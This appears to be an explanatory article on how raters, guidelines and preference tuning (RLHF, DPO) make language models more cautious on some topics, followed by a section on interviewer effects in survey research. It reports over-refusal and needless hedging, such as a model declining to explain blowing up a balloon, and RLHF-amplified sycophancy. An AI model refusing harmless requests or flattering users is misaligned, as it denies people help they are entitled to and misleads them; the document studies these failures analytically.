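# How raters and their guidelines make preference-tuned language models more cautious on some topics than on others

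## How ratings of model answers become a model's caution

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect judgments about which answers are better or safer, then adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The judgments come from raters, which may be people or other models. Raters work from guidelines, which are the written instructions, definitions, question lists and examples that the developer gives them. All the raters whose judgments enter one dataset make up its rater pool. The best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

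Preference-tuned models refuse requests on some subjects more often than on others. This is partly because some requests are more dangerous, but it may also be because of who the raters were and what their guidelines told them to do. Separating these causes requires some knowledge of how a rater's choices affect a model.

### From one comparison to a tuned model

Suppose a woman writes that her father is taking morphine at home in the last weeks of his life, and asks what dose would be dangerous for him. Carers have good reason to ask this. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, lists the lethal dose of morphine and opioids in palliative care among its patterns for questions that sound alarming but are medically safe. The case is still borderline because the same facts could help someone who meant harm.

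The model, which has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples, produces two answers. One explains that the danger depends on what her father already takes, describes warning signs such as very slow breathing, and tells her whom to call. The other refuses to discuss opioid doses and suggests she speak to a doctor.

A rater now reads both answers and chooses one. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Other developers ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually then discard the strength and keep only which answer won. The record is therefore the same whether the rater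 found the helpful answer slightly risky or appalling. Often only one rater judges a pair. To save money, the InstructGPT team had just one contractor label each comparison in most cases, although its raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The comparisons are used to train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected answer's, using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rater chose a refusal over a helpful answer, the refusal's reward rises relative to the helpful answer's. One such comparison changes little, but if many raters prefer refusals when the question is about drug doses, the reward model learns to give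 refusals to such questions a high reward.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without any rater's involvement, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 training prompts, and reinforcement learning then ran on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Whatever the reward model learned from the morphine question can therefore affect the answers to questions about insulin or sleeping pills that no rater saw.

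Developers hold the model back with a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm maximizes, on average,

reward(x, y) − β · log[ P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ],

where P_old is the probability that the model gave to the answer before this stage and P_new is its probability now. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, cautious or otherwise. A small β lets it follow the reward model closely, mistakes included. When the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse for users, researchers speak of over-optimization, and Lambert lists hedging and needless refusals among its common signs in early chat models.

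Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs without one. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the penalized objective above has an exact solution, which lets one write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Substituting this expression into the reward model's training rule gives a rule for training the language model itself. In the morphine case, the rater preferred the refusal, so training makes it more likely relative to the helpful answer than it was in the starting model.

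### Refusal, hedging and uneven caution

A refusal declines the request and gives nothing of substance. Hedging is milder: the model answers, but with so many warnings, disclaimers and referrals that the user gets less out of it. The line between them is partly a matter of convention, and studies draw it in different places. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical question answering in nine languages, counted a refusal only when the model explicitly declined and offered no substantive information. By that definition, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions. The instructions for detecting refusals in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) also cover replies that give only general safety advice and never address the question. If the model had simply told the woman to follow the prescription and keep in touch with the doctor, its reply would have been a refusal only under the broader definition.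 *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calls partial refusals and overly cautious replies "pseudo-compliance" and does not count them as compliance.

Over-refusal, which some researchers call false refusal, is the refusal of a harmless request. One of the models that Kim and Kim trained declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Lambert describes an early chat model that lectured a user on the ethics of killing when the user wanted to kill, or stop, a program on a Linux computer.

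Topic-specific caution is a higher rate of refusing or hedging on one topic than on another when the real risk of the requests is equal. Raw refusal rates can mislead because they don't account for differences in risk. If 100 of every 1,000 health requests and 10 of every 1,000 gardening requests would do harm if answered, a model that refused exactly those requests would refuse 10% of health requests and 1% of gardening requests, but it would be equally cautious on both topics. If it also refused 90 of the 900 harmless health requests and none of the harmless gardening ones, those 90 refusals would be topic-specific caution.

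Uneven caution is harder to identify in real cases. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of the five, basic-science questions, such as those on physiology and receptor pharmacology, made up a far larger share of the refusals than of the test. To most readers, an exam question on receptors looks no more dangerous than one on treatment, so this could be topic-specific caution. But a developer worried about biological weapons might judge their risks differently. The study could not identify what governed the pattern. Any test for uneven caution needs a measure of risk that does not come from the raters being tested, since otherwise their own strictness decides which requests count as harmless.

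### The answer, the rater and the guidelines

A rater may pick a refusal because of the answers themselves, for example if the helpful one contains a dangerous error, or because of the rater's own bias. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give each answer a true value, to which each rater adds a personal bias that can depend on the prompt and the answer. The rater chooses the answer with the larger sum. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the differences in bias behave like independent random draws from one fixed bell-shaped distribution (the standard logistic) centered on zero, whatever the prompt. This strong assumption fails if most of the pool leans toward refusals on medical questions. The differences then no longer center on zero for those questions, and the reward model cannot distinguish the lean from the value of the answers.

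The relevant part of this bias is strictness, a rater's readiness to judge an answer unsafe. If two raters read the same 100 answers and one flags 30 while the other flags 10, the first is stricter. Studies of hate speech that use Rasch models, which are statistical models that separate the rater's contribution to a rating from the text's, estimate a "severity" parameter for each rater, but in those studies a *higher* severity means that the rater flags *less*.

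Guidelines can also decide a comparison, though the equation that Sun and colleagues use has no separate term for them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives an unusually clear example, because the researchers used two sets of priorities. Raters were to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the models. In that evaluation, they could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside any "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

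A rater who sees a slight risk in the helpful answer about morphine would pick that answer under the training priorities. Under the evaluation priorities, the same rater should pick the refusal, because the exception doesn't cover medical questions. If the rater saw an equally slight risk in a helpful answer about removing a wasps' nest from a shed, the exception would apply and the rater should pick the helpful answer. The rule therefore produces more caution on one topic than on the other, even though the rater is equally strict and sees the same risk in both. A rater who saw no risk in the morphine answer could still prefer it under either set of priorities, so the rule's effect depends partly on who applies it.

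Other guidelines name topics more directly. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot whose safety rules listed content to avoid, including advice about medical issues, drugs and hospitals, and financial advice on matters such as taxes and loans. Three US crowdworkers rated each of the chatbot's statements under these rules, and the developers used the labels to train a classifier that removed unsafe candidate responses before the user saw them. Read literally, the rules make the helpful morphine answer unsafe, whatever the crowdworkers think of it.

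Developers also shape the pool of raters. OpenAI's team hired about 40 contractors, screening candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Such screening brings the raters' strictness closer to that of the people who wrote the guidelines, which makes the raters' influence hard to separate from that of the guidelines. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

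Many labels now come from AI models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. AI labels are attractive partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. AI raters can differ in strictness, as people do, and an overcautious line in a rater's written rules can push thousands of labels toward caution.

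### The chain from raters to refusals

For raters and guidelines to cause topic-specific caution, three links have to hold:

1. The make-up of the pool, or the wording of the guidelines, changes the ratings, and changes them more on some topics than on others.
2. The changed ratings alter the learned reward, or with DPO the preferences that the model learns directly.
3. The altered reward changes how often the finished model refuses or hedges, topic by topic.

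Evidence for one link in this chain is not evidence for the next. Groups of raters may disagree sharply about what is unsafe and still choose the same answer when comparing two. A reward model may learn a tendency that the penalty then keeps out of the language model. The InstructGPT researchers wrote in 2022 that more study was needed on how different instructions affect the labels and, through them, the model.

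Some causes of refusal involve neither the pool of raters nor their guidelines. Kim and Kim trained the same base models on the same 256 safety examples and varied only the form of the responses. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in one test set when the training responses opened with a stock apology before giving reasons, and with 71% when they gave the reasons without the apology. Removing the apology left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. This was supervised training on written responses, which usually comes before preference tuning, so a model can already be refusing too often when the rating stage begins.

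Factors added after training can also make a model refuse. Lambert points out that the notorious refusals of 2023 also reflected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its deployed model, and that many chat products run separate safety filters on requests and answers. He thinks it is wrong to blame the training method for such failures, and assigns more of the responsibility to the data guidelines that the modeling team used to balance safety and usefulness. His view fits the causal chain, but a count of refusals in a finished product cannot confirm it, because the ratings, stock apologies, system prompt and filters all affect that count.

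## What a strict rater changes when two answers are compared

Two raters can give the helpful answer about morphine the same low score, yet one can push a model toward answering and the other toward refusing if they score the refusal differently. This is because a comparison records only which answer scored higher. A short formula shows which part of a rater's strictness affects the comparison.

### What cancels

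Write the value that rater j gives to an answer on topic t as

value = quality − c(j,t) × risk + a(j,t).

The weight c(j,t) is how much quality rater j would give up to avoid one unit of risk on topic t. The constant a(j,t) shifts all of the rater's scores on that topic by the same amount, and could reflect a distaste for the subject or a habit of never giving top marks.

When one rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the constant appears in both values. Subtracting the refusal's value from the helpful answer's value removes it:

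gap = (difference in quality) − c(j,t) × (difference in risk).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater picks the helpful answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of picking that answer, measured in logits. Only the weight on risk affects the gap.

Suppose the helpful answer about morphine has quality 5 and risk 1, and the refusal has quality 3 and risk 0. Three imaginary raters might judge them like this:

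| Rater | Weight on risk | Constant | Helpful answer | Refusal | Gap | Chance of picking the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 73.1% |
| Ben | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73.1% |
| Carla | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 11.9% |

Ben and Carla both give the helpful answer a 1, but that score alone doesn't show that they choose differently when comparing it with a refusal. Ben marks every answer about drugs 3 points lower, including refusals, so he picks the helpful answer as often as Ann does. Carla gives the risk four times as much weight as Ann does, so she usually picks the refusal.

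*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, shows the general result. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, such as Ben's constant, they imply the same Bradley–Terry preferences, and tuning on either one leads to the same model.

In studies where raters judge one answer at a time, the ratings mix the constant with the weight. A group that flags more answers as unsafe could therefore be made up of raters like Ben or raters like Carla, and only raters like Carla would teach a model to refuse.

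The constant cancels only if it is the same for both answers. Some raters may find refusals rude, however dangerous the request. That dislike lowers only the refusal's score, so it remains in the difference between the scores and has the same effect as higher quality in the helpful answer.

### When the constant comes back

Some developers collect scores for single answers and pair them afterwards. If different people scored the two answers, their constants no longer cancel. If Ben scores the helpful answer and Ann scores the refusal, the refusal wins 3 to 1, although both would probably have picked the helpful answer if they had seen the two together.

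If answers are assigned to raters at random, these errors affect both models and mostly add noise to the measured gap. They would bias the comparison if, for example, one contractor with harsh raters scored all the answers from the more forthcoming model and another contractor scored all the answers from the more cautious one.

The usual remedy is to keep only each person's ranking. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), which deals with cases such as reviewers scoring conference papers, proves that some methods that use the scores do better than any method that uses only the rankings, even if every reviewer distorts the scale arbitrarily.

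People also seem to score answers differently when they see two side by side. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored answers one at a time and also in pairs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers converted both sets of scores into rankings, which were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. They suggest that raters attend to different qualities in the two tasks, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole figure to constants like Ben's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that strictness measured on single answers carries over to comparisons.

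The constant can also matter again if raters compare answers to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues recommend. Ben would mark down an answer about morphine relative to one about a wasps' nest only because of its subject. This is probably less harmful than it sounds, because tuning compares answers to the same prompt. If the reward model only learned to give every answer about drugs a lower reward, including refusals, the tuned model would behave as before.

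### Two groups and two topics

Now suppose the pool has two groups of raters, and the prompts cover two topics, drug doses and household pests. On both topics, answering scores 2 units higher than refusing on quality and 1 unit higher on risk. Group 1 gives risk a weight of 1 on both topics, as Ann does. Group 2 gives it a weight of 4 on drug doses, as Carla does, but 1 on household pests.

Group 1 therefore picks the helpful answer 73.1% of the time on both drug doses and pests. Group 2 picks it at the same rate on pests, but only 11.9% of the time on drug doses.

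Unlike some Bradley–Terry models, the standard reward model has no term for each rater and learns only from the pooled choices. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, the helpful answer about drugs wins 42.5% of comparisons, the average of 73.1% and 11.9%. The reward gap that reproduces this share is its logit, ln(0.425 / 0.575) = −0.30. If group 1 makes up 70% of the pool, the helpful answer wins 54.8% of comparisons and the gap is +0.19. The gap on pests is +1 in both pools.

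Replacing a fifth of the raters thus changed the learned preference from refusing to answering, on one topic only. The requests carry the same risk on both topics, so any extra refusals on topic A reflect caution about that topic in particular. But the arithmetic does not show that a weight of 4 is a mistake, since Group 2 might be nurses who have seen overdoses.

The learned gap differs from the average of the raters' own gaps because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens toward its ends. In the 50/50 pool, that average is −0.50, halfway between Ann's +1 and Carla's −2. Carla's gap is twice as far from zero as Ann's, but her chance of picking the helpful answer is 38 points from an even split, less than twice Ann's 23. Strong preferences therefore affect the learned gap less than in proportion to their size.

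| Share of group 1 | Helpful answer wins on topic A | Learned gap | Average of the raters' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| 65% | 51.7% | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 54.8% | +0.19 | +0.10 |

At 65%, the two even have opposite signs. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one comparison per person reveals the average chance of choosing an answer but not the average value, no matter how many people are added.

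A split pool can also look the same as a uniform one. The 42.5% could equally come from raters who are all moderately strict and all have a gap of −0.30. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning methods, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Aiyer and Shao show that having the same person repeat the same comparison is enough for an easier task, ranking by average value. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value to be detected. But repeats are scarce in practice. In an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare models, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, or fewer than three each on average.

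### Where hedging comes from

So far the model could only answer or refuse. Suppose it can also hedge, and that the hedged answer keeps 1.5 of the 2 points of extra quality and half of the extra risk. By the formula, a rater prefers the hedged answer to the plain one if the weight on risk is above 1, and to the refusal if it is below 3. Moderately strict raters, with weights between 1 and 3, therefore push a model toward hedging, and only stricter raters push it toward refusal.

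A divided pool of raters can also produce hedging, even if nobody in it likes hedging best. Group 1 is indifferent between the plain and hedged answers, and group 2 prefers a refusal. But in the 50/50 pool, the hedged answer beats the plain answer 65.9% of the time and beats the refusal 55.4% of the time. The refusal beats the plain answer 57.5% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how a reward model settles such cases, where raters' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. If all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a reward model trained on the pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance of beating the alternatives. In this example, the averages are 61% for hedging, 51% for refusing and 38% for the plain answer. The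 researchers point out that this kind of voting gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants a cautious model could pick the refusal every time, even when the helpful answer seems slightly better.

### From a reward gap to refusals

The exact solution of the tuning objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves

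new odds of answering = old odds × e^(gap/β).

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to answer and to refuse, and β is 0.1. With the 50/50 pool, the gap of −0.30 divides the odds of answering by about 20, so the model answers about 5% of questions about drug doses. With the 70/30 pool, the gap of +0.19 multiplies the odds by 6.7, so it answers 87% of them. It answers practically every question about pests with either pool.

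The jump from 5% to 87% is largely due to the weak penalty. If β were 1, the model would answer exactly as often as the raters chose the helpful answer, 42.5% and 54.8% of the time. The result also depends on the starting odds. A model that answered 95% of drug questions before tuning would drop to 48% with the 50/50 pool, while one that answered 99.9% would drop only to 98%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, described the same process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They note that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, can create a reward gap between agreeing and correcting. For caution, the equivalent is a pair with one helpful answer and one refusal. If the starting model rarely refuses questions about pests, raters will see few such pairs, and their strictness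 on that topic will have little effect.

They also tested whether the reward gap predicts behavior. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the claim that differences in reward lead to differences in behavior. But the experiment started from finished reward models, so it did not test whether raters had caused the gaps.

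### What the example leaves out

The example assumes unlimited data, a reward model that reproduces every share exactly, and an algorithm that finds the exact optimum. In practice, these assumptions hold only approximately.

An exact fit is often impossible, even with unlimited data. Within either group, the log odds of plain over hedged, hedged over refusal and refusal over plain add up to zero. In the 50/50 pool they add up to −0.14. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if every such cycle adds up to zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds in every comparison equal the ratio of the two answers' numbers. When the condition fails, the fitted reward is a compromise. The misfit in this example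 is small, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the compromise can reverse the order that raters would give after careful thought.

The most serious simplification in the example is that it treats the two topics separately. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer usually appears in just one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its reward separately. A real reward model must therefore predict rewards from features that answers share, so comparisons on drug questions will affect its rewards for answers to pest questions.

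Suppose a reward model does not distinguish between the two topics at all. If half of the comparisons concern each topic, the 50/50 pool gives a gap of +0.31 on both. With β at 0.1, the model then answers 96% of questions on both topics, so the caution about drugs almost disappears. If nine in ten comparisons concern drug doses, the gap is −0.18 on both topics and the model answers only 14% of questions, including those about wasps' nests, which no rater judged strictly. Real reward models lie somewhere between this extreme and complete separation of the topics. The algebra does not determine where, so the size of the effect has to be measured in training experiments.

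### Why a shared guideline does not average out

A larger pool of raters partly evens out individual strictness. If raters' weights scatter around a typical value, adding raters brings the measured share of choices closer to the share in the population they come from. But adding raters doesn't remove the effect of a guideline they all follow, because the guideline shifts the typical value itself.

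Suppose everyone in the pool is like Ann, and the developer adds a line to the guidelines telling raters to take special care with medication. Each rater's weight on topic A rises from 1 to 3. The gap goes from +1 to −1, and raters choose the helpful answer 26.9% of the time instead of 73.1%. Hiring ten times as many raters would make the estimate of that share more precise but would not change the share itself.

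Agreement statistics would give no warning of this change. Two raters agree if both pick the helpful answer or both pick the refusal, which happens 60.7% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²) before the new line is added. The rate is the same afterwards because the two shares have swapped. If the line raised the weight by 3 instead, agreement would rise to 79%, and a manager might conclude that the guidelines had improved the data. In the 50/50 pool from the earlier example, two randomly chosen raters agree on drug questions just 51% of the time, so a quality check based on agreement would flag that pool but not the new line.

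Two other common checks have the same weakness. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, but if those raters worked from the same guidelines, their choices contain the same shift. Checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits doesn't reveal the shift either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* studies raters who pay limited attention to the answers and partly follow a default. If the default amounts to one score per answer, the model can fit the data perfectly, with the default included in the fitted reward. The extra weight on risk in the medication guideline has this form.

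A guideline can have a detectable effect if it applies to only part of the data. In one part of Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, raters were asked to prefer helpful and honest responses, and in the other, they were asked to prefer responses that did not go along with harmful requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. The estimates reflected the conflict between the two sets of instructions, although nothing in the models' input marked which part each comparison came from. If all raters had been given the same guidelines, there would have been no such conflict to detect.

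### Strain as a possible shared bias

Working conditions might also shift the preferences of a whole pool of raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions come to favor different answers, especially ones that acknowledge the user's feelings at once and offer unconditional validation. They have no data from raters to test this hypothesis.

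The algebra resembles the two-group example, except that the same person can belong to either group at different times. If strain affects a fraction f of the judgments and changes the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the pooled share moves by f × δ. In one illustration, strain affects 20% of judgments and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, so a share of 50% becomes 53%. This gives a small reward gap of 0.12, but with even starting odds and β at 0.1, the favored answer would appear 77% of the time.

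The shift of f × δ remains even if the raters never influence one another, because averaging over many judgments cancels random variation but not a lasting change in one direction. When raters share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material, their judgments may also be correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, would give only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare model answers.

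They expect the shift to be close to zero on neutral requests and larger on those involving grief, abuse or loneliness. It would not necessarily make models more cautious. One of their five predictions is that affected models would refuse less and offer support more on borderline prompts, such as those in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

Most evidence that raters work under strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less on people who rank answers. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters' taste for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content, would require records of individual raters that only the companies hold. The two researchers' planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strained raters cause any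 difference, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model. A better test would follow raters' choices over time. If the choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

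## What survey research knows about interviewer effects

Survey researchers have studied for decades how interviewers can influence the answers they collect. Answers collected by the same interviewer tend to be slightly more alike than would be expected by chance. The interviewer may read a question in a doubtful tone, suggest an answer when someone hesitates, or look likely to disapprove. The methods for studying this influence also apply to raters, although their role differs somewhat from an interviewer's.

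### Variance and bias

A survey company might hire 50 interviewers to ask people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Some interviewers would put people at ease and hear more admissions than others. If these differences balance out over all the interviewers the company could have hired, the estimate is right on average but has interviewer variance, meaning that it depends on which 50 were hired. If people admit less to any interviewer than they would on paper, the estimate also has interviewer bias, because it is too low whichever interviewers the company hires.

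The usual measure of interviewer variance is the intra-interviewer correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between interviewers. It is 0 if interviewers make no difference, and 1 if everyone questioned by the same interviewer gives the same answer. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × intra-interviewer correlation,

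where b is the average number of interviews per interviewer. According to Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, the correlation ranges from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. A value of 0.02 sounds negligible, but with 50 interviews each it gives a design effect of 1.98. The variance nearly doubles, the margin of error grows by about 40%, and 1,000 interviews tell the researcher about as much as 505 independent ones would.

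Even smaller correlations can matter when each interviewer does many interviews. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, cite an average correlation of 0.01 for a series of telephone surveys, in which one person may do 60 or 70 interviews. With 70 interviews each, the design effect is 1.69. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016) argue in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, an analysis of 48 survey items in 36 countries, that academic authors seldom take such effects into account.

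A small correlation does not rule out bias. If all 50 interviewers read the drug question in the same disapproving tone, the answers might not differ from one interviewer to the next, so the correlation could be zero even though the estimate was badly wrong.

### What 50 raters can tell a developer

Raters usually have far heavier workloads than interviewers. If 50 raters each make 2,000 comparisons, the developer has 100,000 labels. With the survey value of 0.02 for the intraclass correlation, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02, or about 41, so the labels provide only as much information about the average choice as about 2,400 independent labels would.

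More work from the same people barely helps. However many comparisons they make, the information can't exceed the number of raters divided by the correlation, here 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 independent labels. New raters help much more:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 41 | 2,440 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 81 | 2,470 |
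| 100 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 21 | 4,766 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 3 | 33,557 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.10 | 201 | 498 |

Suppose raters pick the refusal half the time on average. A correlation of 0.02 then means that individual raters' rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The pool's average has a margin of error of about 2 points, but a developer who treated all 100,000 labels as independent would calculate 0.3 points.

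Tuning can magnify a difference of two points. Near an even split, two points amount to a reward gap of 0.08. With the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), that gap would raise the share of requests a model answers from 50% to 69%.

The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample from a larger group whose average the developer wants to know. If the developer cared only about these 50 people's opinions, the differences between them would not count as sampling error. The formula also assumes that workloads are roughly equal, that requests are assigned to raters at random, and that different raters' judgments are independent. Judgments might not be independent if raters share an office or supervisor.

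The formula also applies to a single average, whereas topic-specific caution is a difference between two averages. If a rater leans toward refusals by 7 points on both drug doses and household pests, subtracting one topic's rate from the other's cancels the lean, and only the part that varies by topic remains. But each topic has fewer labels. If 5% of the comparisons concern drug doses, each of the 50 raters makes 100 of them. At a correlation of 0.02, those 5,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,680 independent ones. If raters disagree more about drugs and the correlation is 0.10, they are equivalent to only about 460.

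### Which questions interviewers affect most

The largest comparison of survey questions supports the idea that a question's subject affects how much interviewers influence the answers. In *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?*, Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues (2025) used ten waves of the European Social Survey, a face-to-face survey that asks many of the same questions across Europe. They calculated 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations for 984 questions in 28 countries, coded each question's features by hand, and tested which features predicted higher correlations. Questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially prone to interviewer effects, as were questions late in the interview and those with showcards, the printed lists of answers that interviewers hand over.

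Earlier studies were less consistent. Schnell and Kreuter list five that found larger effects for attitudes than for facts, and three that did not. They suggest that a simple division into attitudes and facts might fail because people look to the interviewer for help when they don't understand a question or have no ready answer, which can also happen with factual questions. In their own survey, people's estimates of the distance to the nearest train station depended noticeably on who was asking.

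People can also answer differently depending on who the interviewer is, even when the interviewer says nothing unusual. *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* (2010), a review of the effects of interviewers' race, ethnicity and gender, concludes that these effects are most likely when the questions concern attitudes toward social groups or sensitive behavior such as substance use. Researchers commonly match interviewers and respondents by race or sex to reduce the effects, but the review found surprisingly little evidence on whether matching makes the answers more valid.

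The direction of the effect can depend on the pairing of interviewer and respondent. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership*, a study of African survey respondents, cites earlier evidence that people are more willing to voice prejudice against other ethnic groups to an interviewer of their own ethnicity. The effect may also depend on the identity that the respondent perceives. In *Racial Attitudes and Race of Interviewer Item Non-Response*, 92.8% of White respondents who thought their interviewer was Black were right, compared with 76.7% of those who thought their interviewer was White.

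Some of the best recent evidence finds little or no effect of the interviewer's gender on answers. Stefkovics (2026), in *Gender-of-Interviewer Effects in the Measurement of Gender Attitudes*, analyzed 28,567 pairs of respondents and interviewers from 18 European countries. The interviewer's gender had no detectable effect on whether people disclosed sensitive experiences, such as discrimination, and there was only limited evidence that it changed their stated attitudes. This held in countries with quite different levels of gender equality. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank reports in *Research Insights* (2025) that people are more likely to endorse traditional or discriminatory views about gender when a man interviews them. The effect may therefore differ between regions, and a developer could not simply take its size from a published study.

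In Hungary, the interviewers had also filled in the questionnaire themselves. Stefkovics and Messing (2026), in *He Said, She Said*, studied 1,548 pairs and again found no direct effect of the interviewer's gender. But in many cases, the interviewer's own attitude strongly predicted the respondent's answer to the same question. Interviewers may have let their opinions show, or they and their respondents may have come from the same places and already thought alike.

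### Separating the interviewer from the neighborhood

This second reading is hard to rule out because survey companies, to save on travel, usually send one interviewer to one small area. If people there give similar answers, the reason could be the interviewer or the neighborhood, and researchers cannot tell which from the data. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that in three quarters of the countries in the sixth round of the European Social Survey, interviewers worked in 1.26 regions or fewer on average.

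Interpenetrated assignment solves the problem by giving each interviewer a random set of cases. In a simple version, several interviewers work in the same area, each with a random share of its addresses. If the answers they collect differ by more than chance would explain, the area cannot be the reason.

Schnell and Kreuter organized such a study in Germany, with a questionnaire on fear of crime. Their team noted the address of every third household in 160 areas and randomly divided the addresses between surveys. Two survey companies each sent one interviewer to every area, so two people independently questioned similar residents. This arrangement was hard to maintain, and one interviewer refused to return to an area after someone stole his hubcaps. The main analysis covered 2,280 respondents, 264 interviewers and 118 items.

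In a survey about fear of crime, interviewers accounted for an average of 77% of the variation that came from interviewers and areas together, even though neighbors might be expected to give similar answers because they live with the same dangers. The share was 84% for sensitive items and 69% for others, and 83% for non-factual items and 71% for factual ones. Open questions and difficult questions also had slightly higher shares, but those differences could have been due to chance. The shares do not measure how large the effects were. For example, an item about recent experience of crime had a small design effect that was almost entirely due to the interviewers. Since the two interviewers in each area worked for different companies, some of the variation might also reflect differences between the companies.

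A postal survey in the same areas provided a check because it involved no interviewers. Clustering inflated its standard errors by about 10% on average, compared with 39% in the face-to-face surveys. The type of question also made no detectable difference to the amount of clustering in the postal survey. Both results suggest that the interviewers, and not just the neighborhoods, made the face-to-face answers more alike.

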